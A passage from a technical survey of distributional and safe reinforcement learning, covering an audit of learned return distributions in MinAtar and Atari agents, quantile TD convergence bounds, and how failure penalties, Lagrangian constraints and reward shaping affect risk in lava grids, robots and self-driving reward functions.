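Prasad let each agent play until it had visited 2,000 different states, then ranked the states by the learned excess between the two actions with the highest means. He audited 49 states per agent from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. For each state and action, Prasad restarted the game 2,000 times from saved copies, forced the action, and let the agent play on by its usual rule until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

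Two mistakes had spoiled earlier attempts. The first was that copying a game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. An audit with this mistake found all the learned risk to be false. The mistake became apparent because a game with random arrivals had become perfectly predictable, and giving each copy a new random seed fixed it.

The second mistake concerned the distance measure. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and W₁ sums the absolute differences between their quantiles, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The measured excess therefore tends to be positive even when the true excess is zero. In a Breakout state with widely spread returns, this noise floor averaged about 0.07 with 200 restarts and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. An earlier audit counted any excess above 0.05 as real and so wrongly confirmed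 two thirds of the trade-offs, all of which were noise. The floor shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 2,000 restarts reduce its average to about 0.02.

The final audit used two tests. The first confirmed a trade-off if the measured excess was larger than the excess between random halves of one action's returns, which can only be noise. The second refuted a learned excess if it was above the 97.5th percentile of the values obtained by resampling the measured returns. A correction for the number of states tested was meant to keep false discoveries to about 10% of all discoveries.

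### Large predicted gaps, small real ones

The table shows the share of learned trade-offs in the top 2% that the audit refuted. The brackets show the correlation between learned and measured excess over all audited states.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (0.02) | 84% (−0.01) | 66% (−0.04) |
| C51 | 81% (0.02) | 95% (0.05) | 57% (−0.11) |
| IQN | 64% (0.08) | 79% (−0.11) | 40% (−0.08) |

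The audit confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states after Prasad pooled the runs for each algorithm and game, but it could have missed some. Each confirmation test used 200 random splits, so a p-value computed in the usual way cannot fall below 1/201. For QR-DQN, with 245 states per game, no state can be confirmed after the correction unless at least 13 reach that minimum, so up to 12 real trade-offs per game could have gone unnoticed. The results for single runs fit this explanation. With 49 states, at least three must reach the minimum, and three QR-DQN runs had exactly three confirmed states while the other twelve had none.

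Outside the top 2%, the audit refuted only 5% to 20% of the learned gaps. The gaps it did not refute may still be inaccurate, because a small gap can be indistinguishable from measurement noise.

Prasad also shuffled the learned gaps at random among each QR-DQN agent's audited states. The audit then refuted 81% of the largest gaps, compared with 79% before shuffling, so the agents placed their largest gaps no better than chance. But if nearly all the true gaps are close to zero, no arrangement could do much better, and the correlation could not be high either. The size of the learned gaps is stronger evidence. In three of the Breakout agents, the top 2% of learned gaps averaged 0.18, well above the roughly 0.07 that the audit could typically detect.

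The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the learned distributions were wide and crossed, with an excess of up to 0.44. These states made up 14 of the 70 top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN. Wide distributions in these states can't be explained by chance or by a lack of real trade-offs elsewhere in the game.

Hidden information does not explain the refutations either. Among the top-ranked states where the screen largely determined the average return, the audit refuted 80% of the gaps in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. (Seaquest had only one such state.)

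The errors differed from one training run to the next. When Prasad gave the same state to the four other QR-DQN agents for that game, they typically reproduced about 4% of a top-ranked gap. Ranking states by their gaps therefore selects the largest errors, just as picking the highest of several noisy value estimates does. Longer training raised the average Breakout score from 8.6 at 500,000 steps to 14.4 at 3 million, but the refuted share of top-ranked gaps stayed between 81% and 88%.

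### Choosing by learned CVaR

A learned distribution can be wrong in detail and still rank two actions correctly. Prasad took the top-ranked states where the measured CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed and checked which action each agent's distributions ranked higher. The table shows how often the truly safer action had the higher learned CVaR at α = 0.1, followed by how often it had the higher learned mean.

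| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81%, 44% | 34%, 63% | 52%, 48% |
| C51 | 65%, 71% | 28%, 56% | 36%, 57% |
| IQN | 79%, 42% | 51%, 49% | 47%, 73% |

Learned CVaR helped QR-DQN and IQN greatly in Breakout. For QR-DQN, it reduced the average loss in true CVaR relative to always picking the safer action from 1.36 to 0.20. In Seaquest, it raised that loss from 0.30 to 0.65. The samples are small, with 27 Breakout states and 35 Seaquest states for QR-DQN. The Seaquest result is only just significantly worse than a coin toss at α = 0.1 (p = 0.045), but much clearer at α = 0.25 (p = 0.0008).

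The Breakout improvement may have little to do with risk. Suppose one action is better by 1 on average over the worst tenth of outcomes but has the lower true mean. The worst tenth then contributes 0.1 in its favour, the rest of the distribution contributes more than 0.1 against it, and the excess is at least 0.2. If such gaps are as rare as the audit suggests, the safer action usually has the higher true mean too. The learned mean would then have failed in Breakout because it was inaccurate, and the low quantiles would have helped by ranking the actions by true mean more accurately.

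### A corridor with known risks

An audit may confirm nothing because it is unable to, so Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the right answers are known. At each step, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g, which varies from 0 to 2 along the corridor. The gamble has the same mean as the safe reward but is better by g at half the quantiles and worse by g at the other half, so its excess is g.

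The same audit of three QR-DQN agents trained on this task confirmed 143 of 147 states. The other four had g = 0, so they contained no trade-off. The correlation between learned and measured excess was 0.92, and choosing by learned CVaR gave the safer action at least 99% of the time.

A second version used much smaller gambles:

| Scale g | States | Confirmed | Average measured excess | Average learned excess |
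|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

These results show that the audit can detect at least some real trade-offs, even small ones, and that QR-DQN can learn them, but not that QR-DQN could learn every kind of risk in MinAtar. A gamble in the corridor gives its reward immediately, and its size is visible in advance. A risky move in Breakout may make the agent lose the ball many steps later, so the agent has to learn about the risk through a long chain of bootstrapped estimates. Prasad notes that no answer key exists for faint risks of this kind.

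The learned gaps in the corridor are in the right order but too small, and at g = 0.4 they are less than half the measured gaps. One possible cause is the Huber version of the quantile loss, which *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found to shrink the learned distribution in a simple test with two possible outcomes. With its usual threshold of 1, this loss treats errors smaller than 1 as squared errors. For a small fair gamble, the estimate at level τ then settles at (2τ − 1)g from the mean instead of at −g or +g. The estimates are therefore g/2 from the mean on average, not g, so an agent trained with this loss would learn half the true excess.

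### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried three remedies. One was an ensemble of five QR-DQN networks with averaged quantiles. Another was risk-averse training, in which the agent chose its actions and set its targets by CVaR at α = 0.25. The table gives the share of top-ranked gaps that the audit refuted, over three runs per game:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network from the ensemble | 95% | 100% | 95% |
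| Average of five networks | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Risk-averse training | 98% | 95% | 88% |

Averaging improved on the single networks in Breakout and Asterix, but the single networks were worse than the ordinary QR-DQN agents, whose rates were 84%, 84% and 66%. The ensemble did slightly better than the QR-DQN agents in two games and worse in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight of the ensemble's Breakout states, the smallest number it can confirm among 147 states after the correction, so other agents may have fallen just short.

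For the third remedy, recalibration, Prasad used some of the audited states to fit a non-decreasing function that converts each learned excess into a corrected one. On the remaining MinAtar states, this lowered the refuted share from 65–82% to 11–37% by shrinking the largest gaps to 12–22% of their former size. In the corridor with small gambles, the same procedure roughly doubled the learned gaps and preserved 98% of the real trade-offs.

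The evidence shows that an agent's largest learned gaps in the MinAtar games can't be assumed accurate. It doesn't establish Prasad's stronger conclusion that the learned distributions are uninformative and not merely on the wrong scale, because a correction towards zero is appropriate if the games contain almost no trade-offs.

Training the QR-DQN networks directly on measured returns reduced the Wasserstein distance between the learned and real distributions from about 2.1 to 0.45 on the states used for training and 1.12 on other states. The network can therefore represent the real distributions much better than it does after ordinary training. On the other states, however, the refuted share rose from 25% to 33%. The excess depends on a small difference between two distributions, and both distributions can become more accurate without the difference between them becoming more accurate.

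### Full-size Atari

Prasad also audited two public QR-DQN agents trained on the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 top-ranked gaps. The learned gaps averaged 0.184, while the measured gaps averaged 0.000. In Seaquest, it refuted only 2 of 14, because the learned gaps averaged 0.021 and most were too small to test.

These agents had trained without sticky actions in almost deterministic games, so their learned spread could not have come from chance in the environment. The Breakout result therefore shows how large the error can be in a strong agent, but not how well such an agent learns real risk. Prasad tried to train agents with sticky actions for 10 million frames, but they did not reach competitive scores, so they were not a useful test.

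### Where quantile learning converges

Some error would remain even if the agent stored its quantiles in a table and never changed its policy. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that quantile learning in this setting converges with probability 1, but not necessarily to the true quantiles. Each update combines the reward with the discounted returns of the next state and keeps only m quantiles of the result. The error this introduces can accumulate over many steps.

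In one simple task, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the task ends with probability 0.1 after each reward. With γ = 0.9, the true median return is 5.2, from seven rewards. If an agent learns only the median, θ, its target is 1 + 0.9θ with probability 0.9. The median target is therefore also 1 + 0.9θ, and θ settles at 10. The task would have to run forever to return 10, and the probability of that is zero.

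More quantiles reduce the error. With ten quantiles, the top four settle at a value of 10 and carry 40% of the probability. With 51, the number in Prasad's QR-DQN agents, four still settle at 10, but they carry only 8%, and the true quantiles at those levels are all above 9. Rowland and colleagues describe a similar case with two states. An agent with two quantiles puts half the probability on an unreachable return of 20, but an agent with 100 quantiles fits the true distribution closely.

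The end point also may not be unique. In the example with ten quantiles, the sixth can settle anywhere from 4.7 to 10 because the targets leave a gap exactly at its level. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning does not have this ambiguity.

For rewards within a fixed range, Rowland and colleagues bound the error that remains after convergence:

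W₁(learned, true) ≤ (V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. The audited QR-DQN agents use 51 quantiles and γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 98% of the range of returns, so it guarantees almost nothing. With 200 quantiles and the same γ, the bound is 25% of the range.

The bound falls to zero when all transitions and rewards are certain. More generally, if every future from a state brings the same return, a table of quantiles converges to that return. The theory therefore cannot explain the wide distributions in doomed Breakout states. Prasad attributes the errors to the combination of neural networks, bootstrapping and a changing policy, citing as evidence that C51 shows the same pattern without learning quantiles. However, C51's fixed return values were 0.8 apart in this audit, so by the calculation in the section on Atari, projection alone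 could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8.

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves how fast the table version converges. With a suitable learning rate, after an initial period, the largest error relative to the values it converges to shrinks roughly as √(m/T), where m is the number of quantiles and T is the number of updates to each state. Four times as many quantiles therefore need about four times as many updates for the same accuracy. The proof requires a fixed policy and rewards with a smooth probability density, which excludes discrete outcomes such as the 6 or −c in the running example.

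### Later checks and calibration methods

*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reported a similar check on simulated robots. It compares each critic's predictions with the real returns of a frozen policy, including how often those returns fall within the predicted central 80% interval. All the critics had biased means because their training used the lower of two estimates, so only comparisons that remove the mean could distinguish the methods. An agent that used such a critic to estimate the probability of a bad outcome would still get a biased estimate.

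*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts confidence intervals around learned quantities. One test used a 15-state model built from a blood glucose simulator, with severe low blood sugar as the target. When the data came from one continuous trajectory, one of two methods produced intervals that contained the correct value 98.2% of the time by the end, while the other method's intervals did so only 23.9% of the time. The second method's intervals were shorter, so they could easily be mistaken for more precise ones.

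*Value Flows* (2025) replaces C51's fixed returns and QR-DQN's finite set of quantiles with a continuous model of the return distribution. The audit found similar errors under three representations of that distribution, so a more flexible one may not be enough to remove them.

Prasad names two calibration methods that the audit did not test. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, add calibrated uncertainty estimates to a quantile-based DQN. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the size of earlier prediction errors. They prove coverage guarantees that allow for errors in the model, and report much better coverage than standard distributional methods in tests that include Mountain Car, a simple control task. However, the excess gap measures whether the return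 distributions of two actions cross, and intervals can contain the right share of returns for each action without showing this.

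## How large a penalty for failure must be in a grid with lava

A designer can make an agent avoid failures without a learned return distribution by keeping the agent risk-neutral and setting a failure penalty large enough that the safest behaviour also has the best average return. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) stud ​ies how large that penalty has to be. One of its test cases is a grid in which an agent walks to a goal past lava, while random moves sometimes replace the ones it chose. The paper found that too small a penalty can lead to unsafe behaviour and too large a penalty can slow learning.

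A short chain of states illustrates the problem, and a version with four states (start, midpoint, goal and lava) is small enough to solve by hand. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except that a step into the lava carries a penalty of c and ends the episode. At the start, the agent can walk straight into the lava or head for the goal. If it heads for the goal, it reaches the midpoint with probability 1 − p and slips into the lava with probability p. From the midpoint, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and slides back to the start with probability p.

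If the agent always heads for the goal, the value V of the start satisfies

V = −pc + (1 − p)(−2 + pV)

Walking into the lava is worth −c. Solving for V and comparing it with −c shows that heading for the goal is better once c exceeds 2/(1 − p).

| Slip probability p | Penalty at which the best policy changes | Failure rate below it | Failure rate above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
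| 0.2 | 2.5 | 100% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 100% | 53% |

With a small penalty, the agent ends the episode in the lava because walking would lose more reward. With a penalty above the threshold, it does the best it can, but at p = 0.4 it still fails more than half the time.

The same rule gives the threshold for any choice between a safer and a riskier policy:

threshold penalty = ordinary reward given up ÷ failure probability avoided

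At p = 0.2, heading for the goal adds 1.90 in step penalties and lowers the failure probability by 0.76, so the penalty for failure must exceed 1.90/0.76 = 2.5 to make it worthwhile. In the running example, the safe action gives up 1.4 to avoid a 10% risk, so the threshold is 14. Rarer failures need larger penalties because the agent incurs them less often. If the risky action failed only 1% of the time, the safe action would give up 1.94 and the threshold would be 194.

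### The Minmax penalty

The rule requires the reward and risk of every policy, which a designer rarely knows. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore define the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the best policy safe for any task rewards within a known range. A policy counts as safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure, even if that probability is high.

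They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the expected number of steps to the end of an episode under the slowest policy that is still certain to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects failure. Whenever one policy is safer than another, there is some state from which it lowers the failure probability by at least C. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a sufficient penalty is anything above

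(R_max − R_min) × D / C

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the penalty is above this bound but the best policy is not the safest. From some state, switching to a safer policy lowers the failure probability by at least C, which reduces the expected penalty by more than (R_max − R_min) × D. The switch lowers expected ordinary rewards by at most (R_max − R_min) × D, because no policy takes more than D steps on average. The agent would therefore gain by switching, so its policy was not the best.

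The last step works only if the range of rewards includes zero. Every ordinary step in the chain has a reward of −1, so R_max − R_min, taken literally, is 0, and so is the bound. This is wrong because an agent can avoid further rewards of −1 by ending the episode early. Setting R_max to 0 fixes the problem. The bound is then 2.8 at p = 0.2 and 4.4 at p = 0.4, compared with true thresholds of 2.5 and 3.3.

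In larger environments the bound can be far too high to be useful. If two routes past the lava differ in risk by a tenth of a percentage point, for example, C is at most 0.001, and the bound is at least 1,000 times the product of the reward range and the diameter. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so computing it exactly is not a practical alternative.

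### Learning the penalty during training

The practical algorithm estimates a penalty from the agent's own values. In a later version of the paper, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, describe it as follows:

1. While learning, the agent keeps track of its lowest and highest estimated state values.
2. When a transition is unsafe, it replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest.
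3. It passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The method has no new settings to tune and works with any base algorithm. The gap between the highest and lowest values roughly measures how much return is at stake, as (R_max − R_min) × D does in the bound, but the gap is not divided by C.

This omission can make the penalty too small. In the chain with p = 0.2, suppose the agent begins with no penalty and its value estimates are exact. The finished episode has a value of 0, the highest possible. The start is also worth 0, because the agent can walk into the lava without penalty, and the midpoint is worth −1. The penalty therefore becomes 1. This lowers the start to −1 and the midpoint to −1.2, which raises the penalty to 1.2. With further updates, the penalty converges to 1.25, half of what is needed, so the agent keeps walking into the lava. A task with a large reward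 at the goal would have a wider range of values and so a larger penalty. Errors in the estimates can also widen the range.

The method worked in the lava grid, where the researchers tested three slip probabilities, including 0 and 0.5, with Q-learning as the base algorithm. Without slips, a fairly small penalty was enough for the agent to reach the goal by a short route with consistently few failures. With more slips, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. The failure rate still rose because the agent starts next to the lava, and a random move can push it in before it gets away.

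They conclude that more randomness calls for a larger penalty. This holds in the chain, but in the running example the threshold falls from 194 to 14 as the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. More randomness tends to lengthen routes, which raises the threshold, but it can also widen the difference in risk between a dangerous route and a safe one, which lowers it. A slip probability of 1% would be a harder test of the algorithm, because the range of values would be about the same as without slips, but the penalty needed to justify a detour could be very large.

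The researchers also tested a harder version of a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot has to reach a goal, and hitting a hazard ends the episode. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and compared it with plain TRPO and two methods that set a limit of zero on hazard hits. All three alternatives earned high returns but took short, risky paths and often crashed. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures. It also lowered returns, partly because the task rewards every movement towards the goal and a detour forgoes some of that reward.

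In the original task, hitting a hazard does not end the episode, which breaks an assumption of the theory. The agent with the learned penalty still explored more safely than the others but struggled to earn rewards. In a third task, where the agent avoids a simple obstacle, the slip probability had little effect on failures or returns.

### Whether a smaller penalty is always unsafe

The researchers originally claimed, as the second half of their theorem, that the best policy is unsafe with any penalty below the bound, whatever the task rewards are. This is false because the safest route can also give the highest reward. Suppose the risky action in the running example gives a reward of 3 on success instead of 6. Its average reward is at most 2.7, so the agent chooses the safe action, which gives 4. It does so even with no penalty, although the bound is well above zero.

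Nangue Tasse and colleagues corrected this in the 2024 version of the theory. They place the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound, and their definition refers to safety "regardless of task rewards". If a penalty is smaller than the Minmax penalty, the best policy is unsafe for at least one task within the reward range, but it may be safe for others. A designer who knows the rewards can often use a much smaller penalty than one who has to allow for any task.

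*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of a satellite to show how much the task rewards matter. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6.

| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target position | Anything above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target position at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

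With the first reward, the satellite can earn points only by staying safe. With the second, it can also earn points while flying past the target towards an unavoidable failure. The third makes some safe states unattractive because the satellite has to manoeuvre to stay safe. A small change in the ordinary reward can therefore improve safety as much as a penalty a hundred times as large.

### Delay before failure

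The satellite needs such large penalties partly because failure may come many steps after the fatal mistake, and discounting shrinks the penalty with each step of delay.

In the running example, suppose that a failure of the risky action costs c only after a delay of T steps. The action is worth 5.4 − 0.1γᵀc, so the threshold is 14/γᵀ:

| Delay T | Threshold with γ = 0.9 | Threshold with γ = 0.99 |
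|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 20 | 115 | 17 |
| 50 | 2,716 | 23 |

Massiani and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, a large enough finite penalty always keeps the best policy inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel failure is certain, and they assume that it occurs within some maximum time T. The penalty grows exponentially with T/τ, where τ is the agent's planning horizon and γ = e^(−1/τ). To find it, they compare the highest-value state outside the kernel with the lowest-value state inside it and raise the penalty until the state inside has the higher value.

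One example is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches a resting place at the far end, and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the edge. Driving from the edge to the resting place takes 5 units of time. With a horizon of τ = 1, the penalty for failure must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, and 295 if it takes 5.

A longer horizon usually lowers the penalty needed, but only up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 16.5 at τ = 0.3 to 4.3 at τ = 2, then rises towards 6 as discounting disappears. Without discounting, the agent counts the full 5 points lost by driving to safety as well as the 1 point gained by falling, so the penalty has to exceed their sum of 6. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is crossing the edge rather than hitting the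 ground.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar comparison, but its unsafe states trap the agent and charge it C at every step from then on. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, comparing the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C only has to exceed about 0.11. A penalty of that size at every step forever has a discounted total of about 11.

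Both results assume that an action in a given state always has the same effect. In that case, raising the penalty further above the threshold does not change the best policy or the value of safe states, because the best policy never fails from those states. In the chain with p = 0.2, the agent cannot avoid some failures, and the value of the start state falls from −2.6 to −9.0 as the penalty rises from 3 to 30. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random environments in which some policy is certain to avoid failure. If no policy can guarantee this, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task.

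Under the reward rule, a detour of 50 steps that lowers the failure probability by a tenth of a percentage point becomes worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 50,000. A penalty large enough to guarantee the lowest possible risk makes the agent accept any detour that reduces risk, however long the detour or small the reduction. The lava method has this drawback too, and its designers acknowledge that it treats all failures as equally bad. They suggest giving milder failures, such as breaking a vase, a smaller penalty than severe ones, such as hitting a child.

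### What a large penalty does to learning

A large penalty spreads returns more widely, which slows learning, as in the first section, but mainly where the choices are equally risky. Suppose two routes past the lava both fail 24% of the time, but one is a step shorter. With a penalty of 3, the agent must try a route about 160 times to bring the sampling error from failures down to 0.1. With a penalty of 30, it must try the route about 16,000 times, so it takes much longer to learn which route is shorter. It still learns quickly not to walk straight into the lava, because the larger penalty also increases the difference in average return between doing that and avoiding it.

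A large penalty can also stop an agent from exploring. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from BipedalWalkerHardcore, in which a simulated two-legged robot must walk over obstacles. At first, the robot moves at random and is far more likely to fall than to make progress. It soon learns that moving leads to the failure penalty, so it stands still before discovering that walking earns reward.

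They diagnosed the problem by splitting the reward into parts, such as forward progress and falling, and training the network to estimate a separate value for each. The total value is the weighted sum of these estimates. To measure one part's influence, they removed its estimate from the sum and calculated how much the direction of the next policy update changed. Early in training, the failure penalty had much more influence than forward progress, but later forward progress had more.

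The remedy was to start the failure penalty's weight at 0.01 and raise it to nearly 1 over a million training updates. Over ten runs, the robots with the changing weight made clearly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than those with a constant weight of 1. The agent estimated each part of the value separately, so it could learn the full penalty for falling from the beginning while giving it little weight in its choices.

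The experiment is good evidence that the penalty slowed early learning, because only its weight differed between the two groups. It is not evidence of a better final policy, since MacGlashan and colleagues note that the agent eventually learned to walk well without the schedule. The schedule also encourages a robot to risk falls early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on real hardware. (The section on language-model agents describes penalties that cause inaction there.)

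### Risk limits that a fixed penalty cannot meet

Designers often care more about limiting the risk of failure than about the penalty for it. Suppose the agent in the running example is allowed to fail at most 5% of the time. It takes the risky action and fails 10% of the time when the penalty is below 14, but takes the safe action and never fails when the penalty is above 14, so no penalty produces a failure rate of 5%.

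A fixed penalty can even rule out the action that the designer wants. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give an example with three actions, in which the failure probability may be at most 0.004 times the expected reward. The second action is the best one within the limit, but an agent with a fixed penalty never chooses it. The rewards and risks below reproduce the pattern:

| Action | Expected reward | Failure probability | Limit | Score at c = 50 | Score at c = 125 | Score at c = 200 |
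|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Third | 35 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 25 | 10 | −5 |

The agent picks the third action, which breaks the limit, if the penalty is below 125, and the first, which earns less than the agent could get, if it is above 125. No penalty makes it pick the second action, because on a graph of reward against risk that action lies below the straight line between the other two.

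An agent that may choose at random can do better than the second action. If it takes the third action 40% of the time and the first action otherwise, it earns 20 on average and fails 8% of the time, exactly the limit for a reward of 20. A penalty alone does not produce this mixture, because at c = 125 the first and third actions have equal scores, and so does every mixture of them, including always taking the third action.

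Massiani and colleagues make the same point about limits above zero. In their example, the best policy within the limit takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1, but the only penalty that makes this policy optimal makes every other probability from 0 to 1 equally good. An algorithm can therefore find the correct penalty and still return an unsafe policy. A limit of exactly zero avoids this problem in their deterministic setting, because the agent can rule out every action that leaves the viability kernel.

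Mixing policies closes the gap when the limit applies to the average over many episodes and something other than the penalty sets the proportions. Ayton and Williams argue against mixing in practice because random policies are harder to interpret, repeat and carry out reliably, especially with several agents. Their algorithm searches for a deterministic policy and directly checks the risk of each possible course of events. It gives up a few percent of the reward on average to run faster.

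### Adjusting the penalty to meet a limit

The usual alternative to a fixed penalty is to set the limit and let training find the penalty. Let J be the expected ordinary return of a policy, F its failure probability and α the limit on F. The agent maximizes

J − λ(F − α)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty. After each policy update, the algorithm also updates λ with a small learning rate η:

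λ ← max(0, λ + η(F − α))

The penalty rises while the agent fails too often and falls while it fails less often than allowed.

In the running example with α = 0.05, λ rises while the agent takes the risky action. Once λ passes 14, the agent switches to the safe action and λ falls. From then on, λ stays around 14 and the agent takes each action about half the time, so it fails in about 5% of all tries. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final policy fails either 10% of the time or never. Saving one policy of each kind and tossing a coin between them before each episode meets the limit and earns an average of 4.7 in ordinary reward, against 4 for the safe action.

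In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor tested a version of this method on a simulated Mars rover. The rover crosses a grid from one top corner to the other, and hitting a rock ends the episode with a reward of −λ. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, and a random move replaces the chosen one 5% of the time. Shorter routes pass more rocks, and the task is to find the shortest route that keeps the probability of hitting one below 50% in one test and below 1% in the other.

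The multiplier λ starts at 0.6, equal to the total penalty for 60 steps, and has a learning rate of 0.000025. If the rover crashes in 5% of episodes and the limit is 1%, λ rises by an average of one millionth per update. The slow rate gives the policy time to adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes. Tessler and colleagues also include the penalty in the rewards from which the critic learns, so the critic can carry the expected penalty back to earlier states step by step instead of waiting for whole episodes. In both tests, their method learned faster and with less variation than a standard multiplier method without such a critic. The rover took a longer route around the rocks when the limit was stricter.

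They also compared the method with fixed penalties on simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. The table gives the reward, with the torque in brackets:

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,990 (38%) | −0.4 (14%) | −2 (14%) | 1,547 (27%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (37%) | 1,012 (17%) | 957 (17%) | 1,032 (15%) |
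| Swimmer | 94 (30%) | 17 (33%) | 12 (2%) | 73 (24%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (29%) | 1,152 (29%) | 119 (31%) | 606 (24%) |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 worked well for Ant but was too weak for Swimmer, and HalfCheetah earned no reward with it. Adjusting the penalty during training gave a much better balance for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, though HalfCheetah ended slightly above the limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty does the most harm early in training, when the agent earns little reward and can improve its score fastest by avoiding the penalty. This is consistent with the behaviour of the walking robot that stood still. In the robot tests, the adjusted penalty started at zero.

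The method provably converges to a policy within the limit if the agent cannot get stuck at a policy outside it. If chance makes some failures unavoidable, no policy can meet a limit of zero, and λ rises until training ends or it reaches a preset maximum.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues instead add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalize only trajectories that exceed the cost limit. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as motor wear. A fall into lava happens at most once per episode, so the accumulated cost does not help predict it.

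### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

Designers also add rewards purely to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each transition

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, potential-based shaping adds each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, discounted so that the two amounts cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ of the first state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

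In the lava grid without discounting, suppose that potential-based shaping gives cells next to the lava a potential of −3 and all other cells a potential of zero. The agent loses 3 when it steps next to the lava and gets the 3 back when it leaves, whether it walks away or falls in. This warns the agent early about dangerous cells but does not make it more cautious once it has learned the values. Every possible return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the spread of returns stays the same, and even a risk-averse agent that ranks actions by CVaR makes the same choices.

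This holds only if the potential at the end of an episode is zero. If the lava had a potential of −14, the agent would lose 14 on falling in and never get it back. The shaping would act as a failure penalty of 14, which can change the best policy.

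## Crash penalties and risk-averse choice in self-driving cars

The size of the crash penalty determines how much risk a driving agent will take to reach its destination. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much risk published reward functions allow. They used the indifference point, the probability at which taking a risk and avoiding it have the same average return.

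Suppose a completed trip pays 10, a crash pays −100 and staying parked pays 0. If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

10(1 − q) − 100q = 0

This gives q = 10/110, or about 9%. A risk-neutral agent drives whenever the risk is lower than that.

At the indifference point, the car completes ten trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car drives 10.5 trip lengths per crash, or 105 km if each trip is 10 km long. For 10 km trips and a crash penalty of c, the car drives c + 5 km per crash. A car that should crash at most once in 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of about 500,000.

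### What published reward functions allow

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten reward functions could be tested.

The simplest test compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return, so an agent trained on them would choose crashing on every trip over not driving. This can happen when the rewards for half a trip's progress outweigh the crash penalty.

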